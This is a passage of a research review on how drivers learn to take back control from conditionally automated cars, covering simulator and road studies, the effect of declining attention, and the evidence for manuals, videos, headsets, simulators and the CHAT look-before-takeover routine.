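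These results come from button presses that took little more than half a second, with no car to control and no obstacle to avoid, so they can't show how quickly drivers learn to prevent a crash. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that a real driver would not have had so many requests, and that the first might already be critical. Takeover studies can still use their method of tracking the difference between the two cues over the whole session rather than averaging it. Berger and colleagues also cite a simulator study in which drivers braked less with repeated takeovers, which agrees with Gold's model but not with the comparison based on Hergeth's experiment.

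*Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) examined experience in a broader sense, among other influences. The researchers recorded 304 takeovers by 104 people wearing virtual-reality equipment. Some takeovers followed a request from the car, and others were the driver's choice. People who had experience of such transitions and were familiar with automated vehicles were less likely to respond to a request too slowly. The researchers counted a response as too slow if it took more than 3.55 seconds, which is the average response time of 2.63 seconds multiplied by 1.35 to allow for surprise.

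This finding is limited evidence of learning, because people who already know automated vehicles may also differ from others in age, interest or confidence, and those differences could explain their faster responses. The 3.55-second limit concerns only speed, and the researchers left crashes out of this part of the analysis. They studied how drivers changed over successive takeovers, but only voluntary ones. A driver who decides when to take over has already looked at the road and needs no warning. Practice at voluntary takeovers may improve how drivers handle the controls, but it leaves out the hardest part of responding to an unexpected request. Consistent with this, experience and familiarity reduced the mental workload that people reported for voluntary takeovers but had no significant effect on the workload of requested ones.

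### Learning the simulator

In Gold's experiments, a practice drive before the test removed some of the effect of getting used to the simulator. But the highest repetition counts come from an experiment in which participants first drove manually past twelve broken-down vehicles, and Gold's count of takeovers includes some of this training. The curve at high repetition counts therefore partly reflects practice at manually avoiding broken-down vehicles in a simulator.

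A comparison group that drives manually, as in tests of the first takeover, can show how much of the improvement is of this kind if it meets the same hazards equally often. If the manual drivers improve by 0.3 seconds between their first and fourth hazards, and the drivers who take over from automation improve by 0.8 seconds, about 0.5 seconds of the gain is specific to taking over.

### Learning one scenario

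Drivers who keep meeting a wreck in their lane may just learn to look for a wreck. To avoid this, many experimenters vary the scenarios and counterbalance their order, so that each scenario comes early for some drivers and late for others. In a typical case, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) combines three levels of traffic with three versions of a memory task and arranges the nine resulting scenarios in a Latin square, so that each appears equally often in every position.

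With this arrangement, a difficult scenario can't distort the learning curve by always coming first or last. Researchers can average the takeovers at each position in the order, and the differences between these averages will reflect practice rather than difficulty. However, all nine scenarios involve a collision ahead, so drivers can still learn what to expect. A simple Latin square also doesn't control which scenario follows which, and a narrow escape in heavy traffic may make a driver more cautious in the next scenario.

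To find out whether learning transfers, researchers have to change the situation itself. Brandenburg and Roche took this approach in 2020, when they tested whether drivers could apply what they had learned to a changed situation. A new scenario at the end of the session can measure this if researchers add a third group to the two needed for the first-failure effect. Before the final test, one group has had no takeovers, another has practiced in a different scenario, and the third has practiced in the same scenario as the test. The share of the learning that transfers is then

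(*U* − *D*) / (*U* − *S*),

where *U* is the average takeover time of the unpracticed group in the final test, *D* that of the group that practiced in a different scenario, and *S* that of the group that practiced in the same one. With times of 3.5, 3.1 and 2.7 seconds, the share is 0.4 / 0.8, or 50 percent. The same calculation works for the smallest time to collision, and it may give a different answer.

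Gold's data are of little use for judging whether practice transfers to other hazards, since a stationary vehicle blocked the lane every time. Gold also compared the model with an experiment by Kerschbaum and colleagues in which two of the three takeovers took place on a bend. Drivers there took 2.64 seconds on average, while the model predicted 2.30. The model is therefore usable on bends, though it somewhat underestimates takeover time. The hazard was again a crashed car, so the comparison doesn't show whether practice with crashed cars prepares drivers for missing lane markings or a failed sensor.

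### Expecting the next request

A driver who has had a request every few minutes will be ready for another. Gold's gaze data offer some evidence against expectation as the main cause of improvement, because drivers who expect a request should look up sooner and these drivers didn't. The evidence isn't conclusive, because all of them had already had a takeover before the test and may have been expecting requests from the start. Gold also excluded 18 takeovers in which drivers with a visual task glanced at the road just before the request, as drivers expecting one would be likely to do.

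Irregular intervals make requests harder to predict only if the intervals are long and varied enough. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, the request comes at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation starts. Drivers can learn that the automation never lasts longer than a minute, so after 50 seconds without a request, they can expect one within the next ten. A better method is to give every minute the same small chance of a request, however long the driver has waited, and to include some drives with no request at all. If drivers remain as fast under these conditions as they were with regular requests, expecting one at a particular moment can't explain much of their improvement. They may still be generally more alert than on an ordinary commute.

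### Fatigue and time in the session

Fatigue can offset the gains from practice, so drivers may be learning even if their response times don't improve. A tired or bored driver may respond more slowly at the sixth takeover than at the third despite having learned more. Gold cites research in which vigilance starts to decline after 5 to 15 minutes, and notes that the automated drives in these experiments lasted only a few minutes. Fatigue is therefore unlikely to have distorted Gold's results much, but those results can't show how practiced drivers respond after an hour of automation.

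Counterbalancing the scenarios doesn't separate the effect of practice from that of time in the session, because every driver's sixth takeover still comes later than their third. Researchers need to vary the number of takeovers while keeping the length of the session fixed. For example, three groups could drive for 40 minutes, with no takeovers, one takeover or three before a final takeover at the same minute. The final takeovers would give three points on a learning curve, unaffected by time in the session.

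Researchers can analyze just one takeover per driver. *Highly automated driving*, a study of attention and other mental abilities in takeovers, gave each of its 113 drivers a single critical takeover after a training phase, to avoid the overlearning that repeated takeovers can cause. But under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size example, comparing two groups this way would require about 220 drivers in each to detect a difference of 0.4 seconds, the gain that Gold's model gives for each doubling of practice.

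## Checking whether improvement lasts over days and on real roads

A driver who practices takeovers for an hour in a simulator may not have to take over again for a day or much longer. Experiments with drives on several days show whether the improvement lasts. They also show that people watch the road less as they get used to the automation, which is hard to see within an hour. Because practice should improve the next takeover and inattention should worsen it, drivers could be better or worse prepared after a week of use.

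### Steadier steering over five commutes

In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues (2019) had 49 people, mostly staff and postgraduates at the University of Nottingham, make the same simulated commute on five consecutive days. Participants drove for about five minutes to a dual carriageway, let the car drive for about twenty, and drove the last five minutes to work. While the automation was on, they could do whatever they liked. Sixty seconds before a routine takeover, they received a warning to prepare, and 10 seconds before it, a request to resume control. On the fourth day, bad weather ended the automation unexpectedly, and they received only the 10-second request, with an urgent alarm.

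The researchers recorded the car's position in its lane for ten seconds after each takeover. On Monday, the average driver drifted more than two meters to the left within three seconds and was still outside the lane after ten. On Tuesday and Wednesday, drivers needed about eight seconds to get back into the lane. On Thursday and Friday they stayed inside it, though half a meter or more off center. They also weaved less as the week went on.

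Some of the drift could have been deliberate, because the car had been driving in the right-hand lane of two and drivers were allowed to move left. Large and colleagues doubt this, since drivers steered back towards their original lane. Drivers may also just have been getting used to the simulator, which is harder to rule out. In the commutes, they had driven manually for about five minutes before Monday's takeover, but about 45 minutes before Friday's.

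Drivers weaved least on Thursday, right after the emergency takeover, although the difference from Friday was not significant. Large and colleagues suspect that the alarm made drivers concentrate harder. The result is encouraging, but nobody faced the emergency on Monday, so we can't tell how much the three routine takeovers had helped. The emergency was also fairly mild, because drivers had ten seconds, there was little traffic and they didn't need to change lanes.

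The researchers also counted mirror checks during the emergency. Half of the participants had a display that advised them to check for hazards before resuming control, and 36 percent of this group checked both side mirrors. Among the others, who saw only an instruction to resume control, about 4 percent checked the left mirror and nobody checked the right one, even though this was their fourth takeover in four days. Repetition alone had evidently not taught them to check. But the extra checks did not necessarily lead to better driving, perhaps because the situation didn't call for a lane change.

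A display showing the state of the car's sensors made a larger difference. On Thursday, participants with this display had their eyes on the road and a hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner than those without it. That is about twice the gap between first and second takeovers in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. The sensors on the display turned red during the emergency, so part of the advantage may come from this extra warning.

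### Faster takeovers in real traffic

Researchers can study takeovers on public roads without a finished Level 3 car by running a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden human drives while the participant believes, or agrees to imagine, that the car drives itself. *Repeated conditionally automated driving on the road* (Dillmann et al., 2023) used this method with 21 people, who each drove for 50 minutes on three consecutive days on a German commuter motorway. Their routine takeovers took 5.62 seconds on average and became 0.72 seconds (about 13 percent) faster over the three days.

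But takeover times didn't change within each ride, whereas drivers in Gold's simulator experiments improved within a single session. Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023), in *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, also found improvement during a single drive. Their 20 participants drove in rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area while a hidden driver simulated an automated system for congested roads. Participants resumed control faster as they gained experience, and the researchers concluded that people need several takeovers before they can do so easily.

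Takeover times in Germany may have stayed flat within a ride because drivers grew less attentive. During each ride, Dillmann and colleagues' participants spent a growing share of the time looking away from the road, and their longest glances away became longer. But these measures were stable from one day to the next, so participants must have started each ride more attentive than they had finished the last. Inattention could therefore have cancelled out the effect of practice within a ride but not between days. Alternatively, people may need a night's sleep to consolidate a new routine, or 21 drivers may have been too few to reveal a small gain within a ride.

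Rydström and colleagues also looked for after-effects of automation on manual driving and found them close to negligible. This makes it more likely that Monday's two-meter drift in Nottingham was largely due to the simulator. The comparison is limited because cars move slowly in congested traffic, and a clumsy steering movement shifts a car less far sideways at low speed.

At the end of the third ride, Dillmann and colleagues gave participants an urgent takeover request. Participants took over after 5.28 seconds on average. The researchers found no difference from that ride's routine takeovers, which would have averaged about 5.26 seconds if drivers had improved evenly over the three days. The similarity is surprising because drivers usually take over much sooner under time pressure.

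Participants may already have been taking over as fast as they could, or they may not have treated the request as an emergency. Researchers can't put an obstacle in front of volunteers on a public motorway, so drivers who look up after an urgent request see ordinary traffic. Their average of 5.28 seconds would be too slow for an obstacle five seconds away, but they might well have reacted sooner if they had seen one.

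The same restriction applies to the work of L3Pilot, a European project that tested automated driving on public roads. Pipkorn (2021) summarizes five studies of drivers' responses. The three that included a conflict, such as a stationary object that appears when the car ahead swerves out of the lane, all took place on a test track. The study on a public road repeated the takeover request, but without a conflict.

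*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* describes a road study in which participants drove two laps of a ring road in about an hour and had four takeover requests, each after four to six minutes of automation. They practiced with the automation and the request for a minute at the start of each lap, so they had already tried both before the first of the four takeovers.

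### Six sessions without steady improvement

Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2020), in *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, found much weaker signs of learning. They invited 31 people to use a Level 3 motorway system in a moving-base simulator on six days. The system requested a takeover 15 seconds before it reached its limits, for example at exits, road works and stretches with missing lane markings. The analysis of learning covers four drives of about half an hour each, with 14 requests per driver in total. The researchers used the other two drives, which were long and monotonous, to study fatigue.

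Drivers looked at the road within a second of the request, put their hands on the wheel after two to three seconds and switched the automation off after three to four. The time they took to switch it off changed significantly over the sessions, but only because they were slower in the second. Trained raters who watched videos of the takeovers judged between 31 and 42 percent in each session to be good or perfect, with the highest share in the first. Most of the rest contained errors such as jerky steering, crossing a lane marking or forgetting to indicate, and the pattern of errors stayed similar across sessions.

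Metz and colleagues suggest that drivers had too few requests to learn from, or that the situations left them so little choice in how to respond that they had little to improve. The study design could also have hidden a gain. All participants had trained extensively in the simulator beforehand, which may explain much of the difference from the Nottingham results. The session plan in *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur* also assigns everyone the same first drive, which had no road works, while every later drive had some. If the later takeovers were harder, drivers could have improved without getting better scores.

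Drivers did learn to act before the request. The navigation system announced exits and motorway intersections in advance, and many drivers took over at the announcement. In the first session, they rated these early takeovers about as critical as takeovers after a request, but from the second session on they rated them less critical. This improvement comes from knowing the system better rather than responding faster, and it can help only when the system can announce its limit in advance.

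Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2021) studied 61 drivers over six sessions. Some used a Level 3 system, and others used a Level 4 system, which doesn't rely on the driver to take over. Both groups changed in the same way in most respects, but the level of automation strongly affected whether their responses to takeover requests changed at all. Evidence about how Level 4 users learn is therefore a poor basis for claims about Level 3.

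The Level 3 drivers in the 2021 paper are likely the same people as those in the 2020 paper, so it would be a mistake to count the reports as separate confirmations. The two papers share most of their authors and the same design, and Woerle (2021), in a presentation for L3Pilot, describes a matching experiment with 60 drivers divided between the two levels.

### How attention moves away from the road

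People tend to watch the road less as they use the automation repeatedly, though how quickly differs between studies. The change can begin as soon as the novelty wears off. In *First encounter effects in testing of highly automated vehicles* (Andersson, Habibovic and Rizgary, 2021), eight drivers used a Level 4 car on a Swedish test track for about 90 minutes on two occasions, a week apart. They were exhilarated the first time and calmer the second, when they also turned to reading and other activities sooner.

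| Study | Setting | Change in attention |
|---|---|---|
| Large and colleagues | simulator, five days | time looking at the road fell from about a third to under a fifth |
| Metz and colleagues (2020) | simulator, six sessions | time looking at the road fell from 30 to 20 percent by the fourth session, then stayed level |
| Andersson and colleagues | test track, two occasions | more time looking away on the second occasion |
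| Dillmann and colleagues | public road, three days | more time looking away during each ride, but no change between days |
| Rydström and colleagues | public road, one drive | most drivers took up other activities to some extent |

The two simulator studies agree closely, but the one study that measured attention over several days on a public road did not find the same day-to-day decline. Drivers may keep a minimum of attention on the road in real traffic because they could be hurt, or three days may be too short for a decline to show. The simulator figures are therefore better evidence that attention falls than of how far it would fall on a real commute.

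In the 2020 experiment, drivers also spent more of the automated driving time on activities that occupied their hands, such as browsing on a phone or holding food. The share rose from 32 percent in the first session to 63 percent in the sixth. Drivers still looked at the road more when the car was overtaking than when it was staying in its lane, by about five percentage points, and this difference did not shrink with experience.

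Drivers who look away like this are responding to what they have seen of the system, which is mostly the car driving without trouble. Each driver in the 2020 experiment had 14 takeovers over four half-hour drives. Even if the full 15 seconds of every request count as practice, that is three and a half minutes in about two hours, so drivers had much more opportunity to learn that the car drives well than to learn how to take over.

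Zerbe's *Long-Term User Acceptance and Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes a Wizard-of-Oz study on real roads. The motorway system it tested worked at speeds of up to 130 km/h, changed lanes and handled traffic jams, but did not operate at road works, on slip roads or in poor visibility. L3Pilot's final report on repeated use, *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences* by Metz, Wörle and colleagues, combines this study with the simulator experiment and the project's own road tests. It concludes that people get used to such systems and come to trust them, but recommends more research on how people drive immediately after taking back control.

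Attention may keep changing for much longer than a week. Metz and colleagues cite Martens and Jenssen's model of how drivers adapt to assistance systems, in which the first encounter lasts a day, learning takes three to four weeks, and trust develops over one to six months. Drivers then keep adjusting for up to two years as they experience critical situations and the limits of the system.

Metz and colleagues expect people to adapt much faster to automated driving than to systems that intervene only occasionally, because they experience automated driving continuously. Attention in their experiment did level off by the fourth session. But takeover requests are also occasional, so drivers may settle into reading or watching films within days but take months to become competent at unusual takeovers.

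### Weighing practice against inattention

A rough calculation shows how much of the gain from practice inattention could cancel. According to Zhang and colleagues, using a handheld device makes takeovers 1.33 seconds slower on average. Suppose that the probability of a driver having their hands occupied when a request comes rises from 32 to 63 percent, as in the 2020 experiment. The average takeover then becomes

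0.31 × 1.33 s ≈ 0.41 s

slower. If practice alone makes drivers 0.72 seconds faster, the improvement over three days in Germany, the net gain is about 0.3 seconds.

The calculation combines people and measures from different studies, and holding a sandwich may not delay a driver as much as holding a phone. The German figure may also include some effect of inattention. The result is still good enough to show that the two changes are similar in size. That similarity could be another reason Metz and colleagues saw no steady improvement, because their drivers became more occupied with other activities as they gained experience.

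Individual takeovers also differ from the average. A driver who is looking at the road gets the full benefit of practice, but holding a phone adds the full delay of 1.33 seconds. On these figures, a practiced driver with a phone in hand would take over 0.6 seconds later than an unpracticed driver with free hands. Crashes come mostly from the slowest responses, so average takeover time could improve over a week while the most dangerous takeovers became more common.

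In routine takeovers, the loss of attention matters little because drivers have time to put the phone away and look around. Drivers in the 2020 experiment needed three to four of the 15 seconds available, so taking a second longer would have made no practical difference. They rated only seven of 433 takeovers as dangerous. In four of those, they had already resumed control before the request, so the danger came from the traffic and not from a late response. The other studies found either faster takeovers or steadier steering. The benefit of practice, though modest, therefore probably outweighs the harm from inattention in routine takeovers.

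Routine practice at motorway exits is likely to help less in an urgent takeover, and inattention is likely to do more harm. Practice may speed up the hand movements, but a driver who has not looked up for several minutes still does not know what the traffic is doing and has no spare time to find out.

The direct evidence is Thursday's emergency in Nottingham and the final request in Germany. Drivers handled both without obvious trouble, but neither event required them to avoid an obstacle, and neither study compared them with unpracticed drivers facing the same event. A manufacturer could use these studies to argue that routine takeovers become somewhat smoother or faster during the first days of use, but not that urgent takeovers become safer.

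### Separating the two effects

To separate the effects of practice from those of inattention, researchers could spread the two-group test of the first-failure effect over several days and add a third group. One group would repeat the automated drive with routine takeovers. A control group would repeat it without takeovers, with the car parking itself at the end, so that they get just as used to the automation without practicing. The third group would use automation for the first time in the final test. All three groups should do the same amount of manual driving in the simulator and end with the same urgent takeover.

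Suppose that the average takeover times in this final test are:

- 3.5 seconds for the newcomers;
- 4.1 seconds for drivers who repeated the drive without takeovers;
- 3.4 seconds for drivers who repeated it with takeovers.

Getting used to the automation has then slowed takeovers by 0.6 seconds (4.1 − 3.5), and practice has sped them up by 0.7 seconds (4.1 − 3.4). Without the control group, researchers would find a difference of only 0.1 seconds and might conclude that takeover practice is nearly useless. If they left out the newcomers instead, they would see the full 0.7-second gain from practice but miss that practiced drivers are hardly faster than they were on their first day. Researchers should make the same comparisons for takeover quality, since inattention may affect which maneuver drivers choose more than how quickly they take over.

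The test would need about 435 drivers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the crash rate from 10 to 5 percent at the usual significance level. Both Large and colleagues and Dillmann and colleagues planned only one urgent takeover per driver, at most 70 altogether. Smaller studies can compare takeover times or safety margins, but researchers then have to assume that these measures predict crashes.

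The time between takeovers also limits how far these results apply to ordinary owners. Drivers in Nottingham had their emergency one day after a routine takeover, and those in Germany had theirs during a ride that had already included several. These gaps are too short to show how much of the improvement drivers would lose over months. Even after one day, what looks like a lasting skill may partly be volunteers' expectation that an experiment will include an emergency, strengthened in Nottingham by a takeover every day before they reached work. A car owner setting off for work has no comparable reason to expect an emergency that day.

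## Choosing training before first use

Drivers seem to improve most between their first takeover and their second, so a carmaker could try to produce that improvement before the first journey. Today drivers usually get an owner's manual and sometimes a demonstration at the dealership. Online tutorials, headsets, simulators and supervised drives all take more money or more of the customer's time. Text and video can explain why the car hands back control and prepare drivers to expect a request to take over, but learning the movements takes practice.

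### Telling drivers about takeovers or letting them practice

Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems (2017) compared the two approaches in a driving simulator with 110 people. One group received no preparation, another read a description of takeover requests, a third experienced two requests in an introductory drive, and a fourth did both. Everyone then had two takeovers in the main drive.

Preparation helped more in the first of these takeovers than in the second. The first one taught unprepared drivers much of what the others already knew. But an owner whose first takeover is urgent can't treat it as practice, and may not have another for years. Training before first use should therefore aim to help most in the first takeover.

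The description helped more than the practice did. Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020), who compare these results with their own in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, report that the smallest time to collision was significantly lower in the first takeover than in the second, both for unprepared drivers and for those who had only practiced. This is surprising for the practiced drivers, who had already done two takeovers. Perhaps a description tells people what to expect and what to do, while people who only practice have to work it out from two examples. The result fits Gold's analysis of the same experiment, in which practice improved speed but not the safety margin.

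Hergeth and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted the automation. Trust rose in every group during the experiment, but the unprepared group trusted the automation most both before and after. Drivers without training may therefore be the least likely to think they need it.

### What drivers learn from text and video

A written description is the cheapest form of training, but it only works if people read it. Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?*, cite a survey in which 150 of 365 drivers had never opened their owner's manual and the rest had read about half of it on average, so the average driver had read about 30 percent. Participants in an experiment read what the researchers hand them, so experiments probably overestimate how much a manual helps ordinary owners.

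In *User Education in Automated Driving*, Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019) gave one group only basic information, another a manual, and a third an interactive tutorial that took people through specific situations and asked them questions. The groups were small, apparently eight people each, since the confidence limits fall on eighths of a point. Both the manual and the tutorial improved people's knowledge of the system. On a seven-point scale, agreement with the correct statement that Level 3 can't be switched on above a certain speed averaged 4.0 with basic information, 6.3 after the manual and 6.1 after the tutorial.

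Participants then switched between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3 in a simulator. The researchers rated how well they managed, from 1 (no problem) to 5 (needed help):

| Change | Basic information | Manual | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving to Level 3 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Level 2 to Level 3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Level 3 to Level 2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The manual helped more with one way of switching Level 3 on, and the tutorial helped more with the other. Neither helped people switch it off, which is the change most like a takeover. Drivers switched it off without a request from the car, so these results are evidence about learning the controls and rules, not about responding to an alarm.

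Merriman and colleagues used a training needs analysis, which breaks a task into teachable parts, to work out what drivers need to know before they switch on the automation. They identified three parts: scanning the road, spotting hazards, and using knowledge of the system to judge whether it can handle them. In an earlier review, they had found 16 studies of training for automated vehicles, all of which concentrated on taking over. This gap matters because a driver who switches on the automation in unsuitable conditions may cause an avoidable takeover.

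They then tested an online course modeled on the hazard-perception training that British learner drivers take. Of the 96 drivers in the analysis, half read only an owner's manual, and half read the manual and took the course. The researchers matched the two groups for age, gender and how far they believed they controlled events in their own lives. Drivers who took the course improved more at judging when they could switch on the automation, and trust fell in both groups. However, the course was about a Level 4 system, and this experiment was entirely online, so the researchers could not observe anyone driving. In a companion paper, *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, they report benefits for behavior as well.

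This kind of training matters less if the car reliably prevents drivers from switching on the automation in unsuitable conditions, as a Level 3 car should. But Merriman and colleagues argue that designers can't test every combination of road and weather, so drivers' judgment remains a useful second check.

Chen, Guo and Ebnali (2023), in *Is text-based user manual enough?*, compared written, video and interactive guides for conditional automation in a simulator. People who had only the written guide scored lower than both other groups on strategic knowledge and lower than the video group on procedural knowledge. But it was the interactive guide that improved takeover performance. A driver who does well in a written test after watching a video may therefore still be badly prepared to take over.

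Interactive lessons can also hold people's attention better. In a doctoral thesis, Feinauer turned instruction into a game and tested it in a simulator with 65 people, who were more motivated, understood the system better and relied on it more appropriately. The thesis also covers a tutorial given during the driver's first automated drive. *First encounters with the automated vehicle* presents this as a way to save time, and the tutorial also reaches owners who would never open a manual. But the driver starts the journey untrained, so the tutorial would have to cover takeovers within the first few minutes and leave the rest for later.

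### Practicing in a headset or simulator

Ebnali and colleagues' own experiment allows the closest comparison of video and virtual reality. They randomly assigned 84 people, with an average age of 24, to four groups of 21. The control group had no training. The other three spent about an hour on the same material: how the system works, how secondary tasks and misplaced trust affect a driver, and how to take over and hand back control. One of these groups watched it on a monitor. The other two wore headsets and practiced the maneuvers, one with a handheld game controller and the other with a steering wheel and pedals.

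In the test, participants watched a nature series on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car drove. Each of three blocks included an urgent takeover because of a blocked lane, a planned one before an exit, and a handback to the automation, in random order. Every takeover request came with a time budget of ten seconds. These were the results for knowledge, measured before the drive, and for the first urgent takeover:

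| Training | Knowledge test | Takeover time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 4.63 s | 2.23 s |
| Video | 46% | 3.72 s | 1.35 s |
| Headset and game controller | 63% | 2.94 s | 0.53 s |
| Headset, wheel and pedals | 66% | 2.83 s | 0.95 s |

Drivers who watched a training video took over 0.9 seconds faster than drivers with no training, and those who practiced with a game controller were another 0.8 seconds faster. Practicing with a wheel and pedals instead of the controller gained only 0.1 seconds more, which was not significant. Because a game controller doesn't teach drivers to find the pedals, the gain in speed must come mostly from recognizing the request and knowing what to do.

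Training also reduced the spread of takeover times, which may matter more for safety than the average. A driver one standard deviation slower than average took 6.9 seconds without training but 3.8 seconds after practicing with a wheel and pedals. With a time budget of seven seconds, the untrained driver would have almost no time left to act.

The benefits for takeover quality were smaller. Training had no significant overall effect on the smallest time to collision. Only the group that had practiced with a wheel and pedals kept a steadier lane position than the others over the following mile, and this advantage disappeared after the second urgent takeover. The advantage in takeover time ended even sooner, with no significant difference between the groups at the second takeover. In the planned takeovers, the untrained group averaged 2.81 seconds at its third attempt, slightly faster than the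 wheel-and-pedals group's average of 2.97 seconds at its first. Two earlier planned takeovers in the test had evidently improved the untrained group's speed as much as an hour of virtual reality training would have.

The exact figures call for caution. The degrees of freedom in the statistical test of takeover times correspond to about 72 people, although all 84 finished and Ebnali and colleagues mention missing data for only three. The groups with headsets had also driven a virtual car shortly before the test, so some of their advantage may come from being more comfortable in a simulator. The video group had no such practice, so its 0.9-second gain is easier to attribute to what people learned about takeovers.

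Headsets can also make people feel unwell. In the group with a wheel and pedals, 38 percent of people reported moderate or severe dizziness, and 43 percent reported disorientation, so a dealer could hardly let customers drive home straight after this training.

Sportillo, Paljic and colleagues (2018) trained each of 60 participants with a virtual reality headset, a fixed-base simulator or a user manual, then gave them a test drive in a more realistic simulator. *On road Virtual Reality*, a study that reviews earlier work with headsets, reports that the headset and simulator groups responded faster to takeover requests than the manual group. Ebnali and colleagues object that the training did not follow a well-defined protocol. The experiment still supports their own finding that a fairly cheap headset can teach people to respond quickly, which makes training in driving schools or dealerships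 more practical than if it needed a full simulator.

More thorough practice may also help drivers who would otherwise rely too much on the automation. Payre, Cestac and Delhomme (2016) gave 69 drivers either simple or more elaborate practice with fully automated driving in a simulator. Among drivers given the simple practice, those who trusted the automation more reacted more slowly in an emergency. The researchers found no such correlation among drivers given the elaborate practice. This doesn't prove that elaborate practice makes the average driver react faster.

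### Supervised practice on the road

On the road, drivers can practice in their own car, with its real controls and warning sounds. Ebnali and colleagues suggest tutoring in the car or lessons at a driving school, though mainly as refresher training. *Designing a naturalistic in-car tutor system for the initial use* (2019) explores replacing the human instructor with a cheaper tutoring system.

The benefits of supervision are uncertain, but Rydström and colleagues' road study suggests that drivers need several routine takeovers before these become easy. An instructor could supervise the first few at motorway exits and point out a missed mirror check, but could not safely stage an emergency such as a wreck appearing five seconds ahead. Road practice is therefore best suited to routine takeovers and learning the controls, while drivers have to practise urgent takeovers in a simulator or on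 a test track.

Ebnali and colleagues cite an investigation of how dealers explain driver assistance systems, which found that the training's effectiveness varied greatly with who delivered it. A carmaker can give every customer the same video but can't be sure that every salesperson will explain takeovers equally well.

The methods compare as follows, roughly in order of cost:

| Method | What it mainly teaches | Evidence | Main limitation |
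|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | facts and what to expect | Hergeth and colleagues: better first takeover | many owners don't read it |
| Interactive tutorial | facts and when to use the system | Forster and colleagues: better knowledge, easier switching on | no gain in switching off |
| Video | facts and what to expect | Ebnali and colleagues: first takeover 0.9 s faster | no practice of movements |
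| Headset | expectation and a routine | Ebnali and colleagues: first takeover 1.7 to 1.8 s faster | dizziness, little gain in safety margin |
| Driving simulator | expectation and a routine | Sportillo and colleagues: faster than after reading a manual | cost and access |
| Supervised road practice | routine takeovers and the real controls | Rydström and colleagues: improvement without formal training | no urgent hazards |

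On this evidence, a carmaker that can afford only one step beyond the manual should choose a short interactive lesson with some practice. More realistic controls are worth paying for if the aim is steadier steering, but not if it is only a faster response.

### CHAT, a routine for looking before taking over

A driver can respond quickly and still pull out in front of another car. In the week-long Nottingham experiment, drivers' steering improved but they put less effort into finding out what was happening around them. Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020), in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, concluded that training should begin with what drivers know and look at, rather than with how they handle the car. They devised a routine called CHAT, for "check, assess, takeover":

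1. Check. Drivers first check themselves, for example whether the seat is back in its driving position, then look for hazards, in all the mirrors and in the blind spot.
2. Assess. They work out where the car is in relation to others, what the road and the situation demand, and what they will have to do next.
3. Take over. Only then do they turn their attention to the wheel and pedals.

The training was a 15-minute narrated slide presentation. It explained what a Level 3 car can and can't do and introduced the routine. Trainees then saw a takeover scene from above and had to decide what they would check if they were driving the blue car. A commentary gave them feedback and went through the surrounding vehicles one by one, so they learned the reason for each check.

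Shaw and colleagues tested CHAT with 24 experienced drivers. Eleven took the 15-minute course, and 13 spent the same time with a manual based on that of a Level 2 car already on sale. All 24 then practiced a takeover in a five-minute drive. In the test, the car drove itself for about ten minutes, gave drivers a 60-second warning to prepare and then counted down ten seconds to manual driving. Drivers had to change lanes and leave at the next exit. During the warning, another car began tailgating them.

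| Measure | CHAT | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks during automated driving | 37.8 | 15.8 |
| Mirror checks between the warning and manual driving | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Drivers who saw the tailgating car | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |
| Time from the warning to the first look at the road | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Further time before leaving the other activity for good | 1.8 s | 11.2 s |
| Time from the last mirror check to starting the lane change | 4.3 s | 2.2 s |

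These differences are large, especially in noticing the tailgating car, and they involve a weakness that repetition alone had not fixed in the earlier Nottingham experiment. But the course had no clear benefit for vehicle control, as the groups were similar in lane position, steering corrections and smallest time to collision. Shaw and colleagues think this is because the takeover was undemanding, the course taught no car-handling skills and drivers attended only once.

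They interpret the longer wait before the lane change as caution. It could also be a disadvantage, because traffic may have changed since the driver looked in the mirror 4.3 seconds earlier. A car in the next lane travelling 5 m/s faster gains over 21 meters in that time. But the CHAT group also checked their mirrors more during the lane change itself, so they were not relying only on that earlier look.

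A more serious problem is that the course taught drivers to keep watching the road while the automation was on. It told them they were responsible for the car's actions throughout the journey, which is more than Level 3 automation requires. The trained drivers checked their mirrors about once every 16 seconds during automated driving, and five of the 11 weren't doing anything else when the warning came, compared with three of 13 in the other group. Some of their advantage may therefore come from being less absorbed before the warning rather than from following the routine after it. That part is likely to shrink as owners get used to reading or watching films.

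The full version of CHAT also takes too long for an urgent takeover. The trained drivers took 7.3 seconds just to look at the road, though they had no reason to hurry. A driver with five seconds to avoid a crash has no time to check the seat and every mirror. Trainers could teach a shorter version for emergencies, such as looking ahead and then into the lane the driver plans to enter, but they would need to test whether drivers can choose the right version under pressure.

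### Practicing with failures and surprises

The simplest way to practice is to repeat one takeover until the driver does it well. Airlines have long trained pilots for emergencies in a similarly predictable way, but this can leave them poorly prepared for emergencies they don't expect. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three abnormal events that they regularly practiced, presenting each event both as it appeared in training and less predictably, as it might occur in flight. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the events came as they did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the events were unexpected. They had learned how to respond but had little practice in recognizing when to do so.

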